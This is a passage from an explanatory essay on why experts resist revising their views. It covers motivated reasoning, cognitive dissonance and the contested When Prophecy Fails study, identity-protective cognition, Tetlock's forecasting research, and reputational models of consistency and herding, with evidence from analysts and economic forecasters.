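Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist, separated what people expect to be true from what they want to be true in an experiment she published in 1987. Men and women read the same article, which claimed that caffeine raised the risk of a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no such difference. Heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes probably began with similar opinions about coffee, but only the women had reason to fear the article's claim. The test is imperfect because a woman who has drunk coffee for years without getting ill has some weak personal evidence that it is safe.

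In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and drop the conclusion if they can't. Their desire affects which memories they search and which rules of inference they apply, but they feel objective because the resulting case looks respectable. She contrasted this with an accuracy goal, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and therefore think more carefully.

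Her account predicts that bias should shrink as the evidence becomes clearer, because it gets harder to make a respectable case for the other side. It also predicts that two people with the same expectations will judge a study differently if its findings, if true, would hurt only one of them. People may also want to believe something that isn't comforting. Someone who has spent a career warning about a danger might be dismayed to hear that it is small.

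Expertise could make it easier or harder to protect a belief from new evidence. Experts know more facts and more ways a study can go wrong, so they can build a better case for what they want to believe. But they are also better at seeing when a case is weak.

### Keeping beliefs in line with past conduct

Leon Festinger, another social psychologist, proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs clash with each other or with their actions, and that they relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. People can't undo a book they have published or a treatment they have given, so they adjust their beliefs to fit it. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that people will resist evidence against a belief more if they have acted on it than if they have merely held it. Klein had introduced dissection himself, so he should have found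 Semmelweis's claim harder to accept than a colleague would have if he shared Klein's theory but had never sent a student to the morgue. The theory also predicts that people's own actions can change their beliefs without any new evidence.

Festinger's most famous case comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which he wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife, told a small group of followers that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them beforehand. The psychologists joined the group undercover. According to their book, the group had shown little interest in recruiting, but when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the members began eagerly spreading the word.

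Thomas Kelly (the political scientist, not the philosopher) disputes almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which is based on newly opened archives. He shows that Martin and her followers had been seeking recruits for months. They had sent announcements to editors, planned a book and tried hard to persuade visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, he writes, the group broke up and Martin recanted.

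Riecken also influenced the events he was there to observe. The members revered him as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him outside and told him, "I've cut every bridge", and that he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the world being saved only after that. Laughead sounds like someone reducing dissonance, but he was also answering a plea for reassurance from a man he thought was spiritually important.

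Kelly shows that the psychologists themselves applied a double standard. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, yet their book describes this as a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of energetic recruiting. By then the saucers had failed to arrive once when expected, but the date predicted for the flood was still three days away.

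The historian Aaron Gulyas disagrees that the case has collapsed. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, he argues that the leaders became more committed to flying saucers after the prophecy failed, regardless of how their recruiting changed. Martin had a long career as a channeller of messages from Jesus and extraterrestrials. She suggested that the promised lifting up might have been spiritual, and later conceded that nobody can give exact dates. In Lakatos's terms, she gave up a belief in the protective belt and kept the hard core. Explaining away a failure like this is quite ordinary, and it falls short of the surge of conviction that made the book famous.

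In most laboratory work on dissonance, students instead write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some are told they can refuse, and others are just told to write it. Students who believe they had a choice can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the essay's position. An influential 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper found a very large effect with ten students in each group.

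*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 recruits. Students who could refuse to write the essay felt freer than those who were told to write it, rating their freedom at 6.50 out of 9 against 4.44. But this made no detectable difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the policy, students who could refuse ended at 2.60 and those told to write ended at 2.66. Another group, who wrote about something neutral, ended at 2.14, so writing the essay did shift opinions slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

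This small shift might still come from dissonance, since students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than those who wrote about something neutral. But the students who felt most uncomfortable supported the policy least afterwards, and there was no sign that discomfort drove the change. Students who spend five minutes listing reasons for a policy may just find some of the reasons persuasive.

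Critics responded to this failure as scientists usually respond to an unwelcome result, by looking for an auxiliary assumption to blame. Some said the students who were told to write still felt too free. Others mentioned the length of the essay, or the pandemic, during which most laboratories ran the study. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, take the point about freedom seriously, but note that participants in nine earlier experiments reported even more freedom in the same condition, and researchers still presented those experiments as support for the theory. They also ask whether anyone would have mentioned the pandemic or the essay length if the replication had succeeded, which is a good question to ask whenever an expert explains away a result. They tested only one method and don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. But most of the earlier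 experiments had fewer than 30 people per group, and the theory now has less support than its fame suggests.

### Siding with one's group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has argued that people often judge evidence in a way that keeps them in good standing with the people they depend on. He calls this identity-protective cognition. An ordinary voter's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter could lose friends over the wrong opinion. If this is the mechanism, disagreement should follow group lines on questions that have come to signal group membership, and should disappear on equally technical questions that haven't. A person's own stake in the answer shouldn't matter much, and neither should their past conduct.

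Kahan and three colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* with 1,111 American adults. Some saw invented results for a skin cream, in which 223 of the patients who used it got better and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, since 75 per cent of users improved against 84 per cent of non-users, but many people see the 223 and conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect on crime of banning concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream, whatever their politics. On guns, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their side, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were further apart than the least numerate.

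The finding, which would imply that teaching people to reason makes political disagreements worse, has not held up well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand published *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. Any such experiment is also hard to interpret, because liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns as well as in whom they want to please. Someone who thinks gun bans work has reason to double-check a table suggesting that they don't.

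Scientific schools could act as groups in Kahan's sense, because their members review one another's papers and hire one another's students. The parapsychologists and sceptics in Koehler's study belonged to rival organisations, and he recruited them through those organisations' mailing lists. Their ratings are equally consistent with identity protection and with plain expectation.

### What forecasters say when they are wrong

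Reviewers and students seldom find out whether they were right, but forecasters do, at least if someone makes them give dates and probabilities. Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked for such forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He had collected more than 80,000 probability estimates by 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

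A typical question gave three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, growing more slowly or carrying on as before, and the expert assigned each a probability. Tetlock scored the answers mainly on two measures. Calibration is whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Discrimination is whether the forecaster gives higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that don't. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80 per cent chance and six of them happen, and gives ten others a 20 per cent chance and two happen. (These figures are invented.) The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency:

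[10 × (0.80 − 0.60)² + 10 × (0.20 − 0.20)²] / 20 = 0.02

Zero would be perfect. Discrimination compares each group's actual frequency with the overall frequency, which here is 8 in 20, or 0.40:

[10 × (0.60 − 0.40)² + 10 × (0.20 − 0.40)²] / 20 = 0.04

A higher score is better. Both measures are needed, because a forecaster who said 40 per cent every time would have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

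The experts predicted only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists in a region did not predict noticeably better than experts from other fields who only followed the news.

The experts' style of thinking affected the accuracy of their forecasts more than their knowledge did. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between hedgehogs and foxes, two types he took from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and extend it confidently to new cases. Foxes draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and are readier to qualify their claims. Foxes were better forecasters on both measures. Hedgehogs did worst when they held extreme views and made long-range forecasts within their own specialty, where they had the most knowledge with which to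 build a story. Hedgehogs could be Marxists or believers in free markets, and political leaning mattered much less than thinking style.

When Tetlock asked people to imagine in detail how various outcomes might come about, foxes tended to find too many of them plausible, and the probabilities they gave could add up to well over 100 per cent. Hedgehogs were less prone to this error because they dismissed most of the scenarios.

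Tetlock also measured how forecasters changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked some of them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. Bayes' rule can then be used to calculate how much their confidence should change once the outcome is known. For example, an expert might be 80 per cent confident in a theory and think an outcome has a 20 per cent chance if the theory is right and a 60 per cent chance if its rival is (these figures are also invented). If that outcome occurs, the expert's odds should fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent. The calculation uses only the expert's own estimates, so an expert who stays near 80 per cent is being inconsistent with them.

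Experts whose forecasts came true readily became more confident in their beliefs. Those whose forecasts failed lost much less confidence than they should have, judging by their own earlier probability estimates, and the gap was larger for hedgehogs than for foxes. Many also misremembered their original forecasts as closer to what had happened.

The forecasters who had been wrong gave reasons for not changing their minds. Tetlock called these reasons belief-system defences and described seven. The Soviet and Canadian examples in the table below are based on forecasts he collected, and the last column lists what might make each defence reasonable.

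| Defence | Example | When it deserves credit |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | Rapid market reform would have revived Russia's economy, but the government never fully carried it out | The expert named the conditions in advance |
| An outside shock intervened | Israel and the Palestinians were heading for peace until an assassin killed Yitzhak Rabin | The shock lay outside the theory and was large enough to change the outcome |
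| I was almost right | The Communist Party would have kept power if the plotters of the August 1991 coup had been more competent | The expert also admits to near misses after successful forecasts |
| Only the timing was off | Quebec has not left Canada yet, but it will | The expert sets a new date and loses confidence if it passes |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody could have foreseen the end of the Soviet Union | The expert's original forecasts were cautious |
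| It was the right mistake | Overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it | The expert kept the odds separate from the cost of error beforehand |
| Unlikely things happen | I gave it only a 20 per cent chance, but that is not zero | Over many forecasts, such events happen about one time in five |

Some of these defences are reasonable in particular cases. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995, so a forecaster who had expected Canada to break up had come close. But the experts used the defences unevenly, which shows they were protecting their beliefs. Those whose forecasts had failed endorsed them more strongly than those whose forecasts had succeeded, and those who relied on them most lowered their confidence least. Tetlock summed this up in the title of a 1998 article, *I was not almost wrong but I was almost right*. Few of the forecasters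 who had correctly expected Canada to stay together said they had been lucky, though they would have been equally justified in saying so.

Tetlock tested several defenses of the hedgehogs by adjusting the scores for experts who had harder questions, for those who thought it worse to miss a war than to predict one that never came, and for those who said they had almost been right. The adjustments narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it, which suggests that the excuses perhaps had some merit, but less than the people making them thought.

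Tetlock's method can't show why the experts did this. A forecaster who says "only the timing was off" may be protecting a theory or a reputation as a pundit. Tetlock promised his participants confidentiality, which should have reduced their concern for reputation but not removed it, because people also like to look competent to a psychologist.

### Whether expertise makes it worse

The specialists in Tetlock's study forecast no better than well-read outsiders, and hedgehogs did worst on their own subject, which could mean that knowledge itself makes people rigid. Chess is a good place to check, because ratings measure players' skill precisely. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players positions with two solutions, a well-known winning pattern and a shorter but less familiar one, and asked them to find the shortest win. Psychologists call the tendency of a familiar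 solution to block a better one the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

The players often found the familiar win and missed the shorter one, although they could find the shorter win when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked. With the familiar solution available, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations below them. In another experiment, the researchers tracked players' eyes and found that players who said they were looking for a better move kept looking at the squares that mattered for the move they had already found. The first idea that comes to mind directs attention towards whatever fits it, and the player honestly reports having searched. This explanation doesn't require a wish to keep the idea or loyalty to a group.

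But in the same research, the stronger the players were, the less the familiar solution misled them. The researchers concluded that experts can be inflexible, but less so as their skill increases. Chess players get quick, clear feedback, though, while someone who interprets Kremlin politics may wait years for any.

Feeling like an expert might make people less open to other views, even if real expertise doesn't. Victor Ottati and colleagues proposed in 2015 that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than novices, and that people who see themselves as experts become more dogmatic as a result. They called this the earned dogmatism effect. In some of their experiments, people took either an easy test that made them feel knowledgeable or a difficult one that made them feel ignorant, then answered questions about how open they were to other views. Those who felt knowledgeable were less open.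 When Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018, only some of the ways of making people feel expert produced the effect. The participants were ordinary people who had been made to feel expert for a few minutes, and long training may affect people differently.

Comparisons between scientists and other people have given mixed results. Mahoney mentions a small study he ran with a colleague, in which 15 Protestant ministers tried to disprove their hypotheses almost twice as often as 30 scientists did on the same reasoning problems. *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023), a conference poster, reports that psychologists' opinions of invented studies depended more on their prior beliefs than undergraduates' did. But only the psychologists, who were graduate students and faculty, could recognise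 weak experimental results. Their training made them better at judging evidence, but it also gave them stronger opinions about what the evidence should show.

Kahan himself produced the clearest evidence that training can protect judgment. In 2016, he and his colleagues asked 253 sitting judges, along with lawyers, law students and members of the public, to interpret statutes. They chose details of the cases to appeal to one political side or the other. Members of the public read the law in ways that fitted their values, and law students did so only slightly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers showed no such pattern. Yet the same judges were as divided as the public over climate change and legalising marijuana, so whatever protected their legal judgment did not extend to questions outside the law.

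## Why changing one's mind in public can cost an expert

Selective scrutiny, motivated reasoning, dissonance and group loyalty affect what experts believe. But even an expert who weighs evidence perfectly may have a reason to defend a view he or she has privately given up. Other people have to judge the expert's competence, usually without being able to check the answers, and they may take a change of mind as a sign that the expert never knew much. Reputational concern is the weight speakers give to what others will infer about them. It can lead to consistency signalling, which means repeating an earlier position because a reversal would look incompetent.

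### A model with no bias in it

*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) models an expert who answers the same question twice in public. The correct answer is either red or blue, and both are equally likely at first. Strong experts know the correct answer. Weak experts instead get a private clue before each answer. Each clue is more likely to be right than wrong, and the second is at least as accurate as the first. Weak experts combine the clues correctly, using Bayes' rule. Observers know what share of experts are strong but not which ones, and they never learn the correct answer.

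An expert's payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus β times the probability that observers assign to the expert being weak. If β is 1 and observers go from certain that the expert is strong to certain that the expert is weak, the payoff falls by as much as it would for a wrong answer instead of a right one.

In the first round neither answer looks better to observers, so weak experts simply follow their clue. Suppose that it favours red, and that the second clue then favours blue. Write α for the share of strong experts and *l* for the probability, given both clues, that red is right. If all experts repeat themselves, repetition tells observers nothing, and they go on thinking that the expert is weak with probability 1 − α. If the expert switches, they conclude that he or she is certainly weak. The two choices are therefore worth:

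- Repeating red: *l* − β(1 − α)
- Switching to blue: (1 − *l*) − β

Repeating is at least as good when

αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*

The left side is the reputation the expert keeps by repeating their earlier view, and the right side is the accuracy they give up.

Say the first clue is right 60 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Then:

*l* = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27

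The expert now thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that the first answer was wrong. The right side of the condition is 0.45, so if half of all experts are strong, an expert with a β above about 0.91 will repeat that answer anyway. At a β of 0.91, the expert cares slightly more about being right than about looking strong.

The table shows how this threshold changes with the accuracy of the second clue and the share of strong experts. The first clue is right 60 per cent of the time throughout.

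| Accuracy of second clue | Chance the first answer was right | β needed if half of experts are strong | β needed if nine in ten are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 7% | 1.71 | 0.95 |

Experts find better evidence harder to ignore. But the last column shows that weak members of a respected profession give in more easily to the pressure to ignore it. Observers start with a high opinion of them, so they have more to lose.

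The audience is also less well informed. If weak experts followed the evidence, their second answers would be right 80 per cent of the time. When they all repeat their first answers, they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as the first time, and the audience doesn't benefit from the better clue. A listener who hears such an expert give the same answer again should be no more confident than before.

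This argument depends on how observers interpret a reversal. If every expert repeats the first answer, observers never see a reversal, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should infer from one. Falk and Zimmermann assume that they would infer weakness. They argue that strong experts have the most to lose by switching, and that if a few experts cared nothing for reputation, only the weak ones among them would switch. That is reasonable in a model where strong experts are never wrong. But the best real experts do make mistakes, and may be quicker than others to notice them. Observers who believed this might not think less of an expert for a reversal. The model assumes, but does not show, that scientists who admit an error lose standing.

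If β is small enough (below about 0.71 with the figures above), the model also has an outcome in which weak experts follow the evidence. Some experts then reverse themselves, and because only weak experts do so, observers are right to think less of them. The penalty for changing one's mind therefore need not come from prejudice.

Falk and Zimmermann add that the penalty for changing one's mind should disappear when everyone knows that circumstances have changed, because sticking to an old answer then looks rigid or even stupid. They think this is why politicians who change position try so hard to explain what is different now.

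### Whether people reward consistency

To test the model, Falk and Zimmermann showed students a text for a minute and asked them to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in it. The students then did the same with a second text, which they knew contained the same number of e's. In one version of the experiment, 32 other students each chose one of two estimators to do a third task, and earned more if the one they chose did well. They saw only the gap between each estimator's two answers, and three quarters chose the estimator with the smaller gap.

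The estimators seem to have expected this. Their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among the 72 students who did the task without anyone choosing between them. Among those 72, students whose two answers were closer together also tended to be more accurate, so consistency was a fair guide to ability. When someone was choosing, consistency was no longer related to accuracy, presumably because poor estimators had also made their answers match.

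In another experiment, they tested whether people neglect useful information after committing to an answer. Fifty-four students estimated the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000, and earned more the closer they came. Twenty-eight first wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded, while the other 26 only looked at the bowl. Everyone then read that an earlier group's average guess had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth.

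This advice was good, since 23 of the 28 students who had committed themselves would have done better to adopt the group's figure than to keep their first estimate. But only 28 per cent of them gave a final estimate within 300 peas of the group's figure, compared with 54 per cent of the students who had not committed themselves. On average, the committed students' final estimates were 512 peas further from the true number than the other students' estimates, and they earned less as a result.

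This was a small experiment, and it doesn't show that reputation was the cause. The experimenter had seen the students' first estimates, but nobody was going to hire or promote the students because of them. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), a later study of the same effect, concluded that an internal desire to be consistent explains it well. That makes the pea experiment closer to an example of dissonance than of signalling. The letter-counting experiment is better evidence for signalling, because the task was the same in both versions and only the audience differed. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2024) also describes an experiment by Berg and colleagues that compared the two explanations directly. When people stuck to a mistaken course of action, a wish to look well informed explained it better than a desire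 for consistency did.

People can feel bound by an answer they have given, even an offhand one. In the middle of a long questionnaire, Falk and Zimmermann asked some students how much of a hypothetical 15 euros they would give to charity. When the same students later received a real 15 euros, they gave 5.38 on average, and about two thirds gave exactly the sum they had named. Students who had not seen the question gave an average of 7.63. An expert who gives a journalist a quick opinion before reading the evidence may similarly feel bound by it. Falk and Zimmermann warn that committees may reach worse decisions if they ask members for their views halfway through deliberations.

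### Bold beginners and cautious veterans

In Falk and Zimmermann's model, everybody's first answer is honest. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager whose investment decisions are distorted from the start by the wish to look like a fast learner. Able managers have better private information, so they have good reason to react to it strongly. A new manager therefore exaggerates in order to look able. Later, a large change of course would suggest that the manager's earlier information was poor, so the manager changes too little.

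Such a manager overreacts to early evidence and underreacts to later evidence, despite privately understanding both correctly. To an observer, this underreaction would look much like cognitive dissonance, as Prendergast and Stole point out.

Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, offer a different explanation for caution among established experts. In their model, an expert advises people on whether to take a risk, as a surgeon does when recommending an operation. The operation succeeds only if it was the right choice and the patient makes the effort to recover, and patients make more effort for surgeons they trust.

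Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation is the right choice 80 per cent of the time when a competent surgeon recommends it and 50 per cent of the time when an incompetent one does. If patients make the necessary effort 90 per cent of the time, a competent surgeon's operations fail 28 per cent of the time and an incompetent one's fail 55 per cent. A failure then roughly halves the odds that the surgeon is competent. If patients make the effort only 30 per cent of the time, the failure rates are 76 and 85 per cent, and a failure lowers the odds by only about a tenth because the patient is so often to blame. A success multiplies the odds by 1.6 in both cases.

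Trusted surgeons have more to lose from a failure than less trusted ones but no more to gain from a success, so they will want stronger evidence before they recommend an operation. Lukyanov and Vlasova call this reputational conservatism.

The basic model assumes that failures reveal at least as much about the expert as successes do, and that cautious advice reveals nothing about the adviser. The second assumption fits surgery, where nobody learns whether an operation that never took place would have worked. It fits less well when a scientist dismisses a danger, because the danger may turn out to be real, and people will then remember who dismissed it.

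### Safety in numbers

Experts also have to consider what other experts are saying. In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a well-known model of herding, in which people move their stated views towards those of their peers because being wrong alone hurts their reputation more than being wrong with others.

The key assumption is that able people tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine that half of all forecasters are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. Anna and Ben each make an honest forecast, and then everyone learns what happened. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that Ben is able:

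| | Anna was right | Anna was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben was right | 65% | 53% |
| Ben was wrong | 13% | 46% |

If Ben is wrong alone, his reputation falls from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. If Anna was wrong too, he hardly suffers, because two able forecasters would have made the same mistake. Being right also helps his reputation more if Anna was right too. So if Ben speaks second, he has a reason to copy her regardless of his own evidence. If other experts do the same, their agreement may reflect only one piece of evidence.

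The argument holds only if able forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a wrong forecast would lower Ben's reputation to 29 per cent whatever Anna had said.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, who study strategic forecasting, found that a forecaster may move towards the accepted view even with no colleague to copy. For example, everyone might expect an economy to grow by 2 per cent, while one economist's private research points to 4 per cent. She trusts both sources equally, so her honest forecast is 3 per cent. If she publishes that forecast, observers can work out that her research pointed to 4, and they will judge her research by how close it was to actual growth. She expects growth to be 3 per cent, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 3. To give that impression, she has to forecast 2.5.

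Observers who realise the economist is shading her forecast will adjust for it, which gives her a reason to shade it further, and eventually they can't trust any precise number she gives. Lukyanov and Vlasova conclude that experts pool their messages, giving the same message for a range of private estimates, and so disclose only coarse information. The economist might credibly say that growth will be above average, but not by how much.

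Ottaviani and Sørensen also studied contests in which only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. There the incentive is reversed, and forecasters exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus. If most forecasts are close to 2 per cent, a forecaster who says 3.5 is less likely to be close to the truth than one who says 2, but has fewer rivals to beat if the result is near 3.5.

These theories can't all be right about the same people. Their sharpest disagreement is about age. Researchers who test the herding theory usually assume that young experts have the most to fear, because employers know so little about them. The predictions then look like this:

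| Theory | New experts | Established experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prendergast and Stole | Exaggerate what they have found | Change their position too little |
| Scharfstein and Stein, with more at stake for the young | Stay close to their peers | Feel freer to disagree |
| Lukyanov and Vlasova | Recommend risks more readily | Want stronger evidence before recommending a risk |
| Falk and Zimmermann | Repeat whatever they have said in public | Do the same |

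### What analysts and forecasters do

Security analysts, who forecast company earnings for brokerage firms, are useful for testing these predictions because their forecasts and careers are both on record. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when their accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts who know this have a good reason to stay close to the consensus.

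In the 1998 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues reported that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones and published their forecasts earlier. This supports the herding theory and counts against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that younger people are impetuous. But older analysts also revised their forecasts less often, as Prendergast and Stole predict.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts with more experience and better records of accuracy were more likely to make bold forecasts. This may not be a fair test of reputational conservatism, which it appears to contradict, because analysts with good records may have better information and therefore good reason to disagree with the consensus. Also, if firms dismiss young analysts whose bold forecasts fail, the bold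 analysts who remain into later years will be the skilled or lucky ones.

The evidence on economists who forecast growth and inflation is more confusing. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that they made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), Lamont used the forecasts that 118 economists and 15 statistical models made for *Business Week* between 1971 and 1992. It also reports that economists' growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus for every ten years of experience, which is a lot when growth is often only 2 or 3 per cent.

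Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names began making much more radical forecasts. Age therefore probably doesn't explain the change. Lamont's explanation was that firm owners want publicity more, and radical forecasts attract it.

Later studies mostly support the point about publicity but not the one about age. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) studied a panel of economists whose names the *Wall Street Journal* printed beside their forecasts. Independent forecasters again made more radical predictions than those at banks and securities firms, but forecasters did not become more radical with age.

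*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradict his. It suggests that a difference in method between the two surveys could account for both results. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey does not publish forecasters' names with their forecasts, so a radical forecast brings no publicity. If this explains the contradiction, it would be a real example of experts saying one thing in public and another when their names are withheld. But the explanation is incomplete, because forecasts also differed by the kind of firm the forecaster worked for in another survey that doesn't name its respondents, according to a study Mitchell and Pearce mention.

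Economic forecasters as a group don't look rigid, either. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically change their forecasts too much in response to news. This counts against the view that public commitment always makes experts stubborn. It is easier to reconcile with the view of Falk and Zimmermann, who would not expect forecasters to be penalized for revising, because everyone knows that the economy has changed since the last forecast and a new number doesn't imply that the old one was foolish.

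Whether concern for reputation leads experts to agree with their peers or stand out seems to depend on who pays them. A junior analyst at a brokerage can lose a job by standing out, while a consultant with his own firm can lose clients if he doesn't, and neither pressure makes their forecasts more accurate.

### When a committee has something to hide

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely tell what an expert privately knew, so Renes and Visser ran an experiment in which they controlled the information. Half of their 282 participants, mostly students, worked in pairs as committees, and the other half judged them. In each round, a pair decided whether to approve a project that was equally likely to gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member had a two-in-three chance of being "able" for that round, which meant receiving a clue that was certain to be right. The others received a clue no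 better than a coin toss. Nobody knew who was able.

The two members could compare their clues in private. If the clues conflicted, at least one member lacked ability. Conflicting clues also cancelled out, so approving the project would lose 5 points on average and the pair should have rejected it.

Rejecting a project, however, makes a pair look less able to evaluators. A pair that follows the evidence approves a project only if it has two favourable clues, and agreement between clues is a sign of ability. Evaluators who reason correctly should think each member 77 per cent likely to be able after an approval, but only 61 per cent after a rejection. In some sessions, members earned a point for every percentage point in the evaluators' ratings. Approving a project on conflicting clues would lose them 5 points on average, but could earn them up to 16 through higher ratings. In theory, pairs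 rewarded for ratings should approve such projects about a third of the time. They shouldn't always approve them, because evaluators who expect this will be less impressed by approvals. Pairs that earned nothing from ratings should never approve a project on conflicting clues.

Evaluators gave higher ratings after approvals. But while both kinds of committee sometimes approved projects on conflicting clues, those that cared about their ratings did so no more often than those that didn't. Renes and Visser saw signs that something else about the laboratory setting led the committees without ratings to make extra mistakes, which may have hidden part of the effect of reputation.

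In some sessions, members could also tell the evaluators how confident they were. Evaluators gave higher ratings to members who expressed more confidence, and about half of the members who cared about their ratings said things that depended on the clues they had received. In theory, these members should all have sounded equally confident, since nothing stopped them from exaggerating, and evaluators should have ignored what they said.

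The participants were about 21 years old and earned roughly 20 to 25 euros each. Professionals with careers at stake may learn to exploit an audience more fully. Still, some people in the experiment were more honest than the models predict, which is a reason not to assume that experts will bluff whenever it benefits them.

Renes and Visser also describe an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which the effect of reputation did appear. When outsiders could see how a committee deliberated, its members shared less information, were less willing to change their minds, and made worse decisions. A private meeting lets people drop a mistaken view before anyone outside has heard it, but outsiders then can't tell how much the members disagreed.

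### When reputation rewards accuracy

Observers in Falk and Zimmermann's model never find out who was right. If they always learned the right answer soon after the expert's second statement, an expert who had repeated a wrong answer would look weak anyway. Repeating would then protect the expert's reputation only in the 27 per cent of cases where the first answer was right. With the earlier figures, β would have to be about 2.7, instead of 0.91, before the expert ignored the better clue.

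In this version, an expert who switches to the right answer still looks weaker than colleagues who had it from the start. Feedback removes the advantage of being stubborn, but it doesn't make a change of mind look good.

Security analysts get feedback of this kind because companies regularly publish their earnings. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage house. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when an analyst's own firm had helped the company sell its shares to investors. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock-market mania of the late 1990s. Earnings were just as public in these cases, but employers had other reasons to value an analyst.

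Feedback is also useless if nobody tracks whether experts were right. Economic forecasters find out within a year or so, and readers could check too by looking at old magazines. Yet Lamont concluded, according to The University of Chicago Magazine, that bad predictions don't hurt a forecaster as much as good ones help. If so, a forecaster can benefit from making many radical predictions even when most of them are wrong.

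How settled opinion is beforehand may also matter. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Meloso and colleagues in which evaluators rated a speaker after seeing the outcome. Speakers were more truthful when the outcome had been more uncertain beforehand. This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's account, since a forecaster has less reason to move a forecast towards the accepted view when there hardly is one. The result also suggests that experts are most tempted to hide a finding when it contradicts what nearly everyone believes, which is when other people most need to hear it.

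Many questions that governments ask experts have none of these safeguards. The answer may take decades, as with some claims about AI, and the expert may have retired by then. Experts can still make a later change of mind less damaging by saying in advance which results would persuade them. If one of those results comes in, observers can see what has changed, and experts who switch are doing what they said they would.

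## Whether scientists do change their minds, and what it costs them

Planck's principle, which the economist Paul Samuelson later shortened to science progressing funeral by funeral, combines two claims that researchers can check separately. One is that older scientists accept new theories more slowly than younger ones. The other is that a field changes mainly because new people replace the old, rather than because people change their minds.

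### Age and the acceptance of new theories

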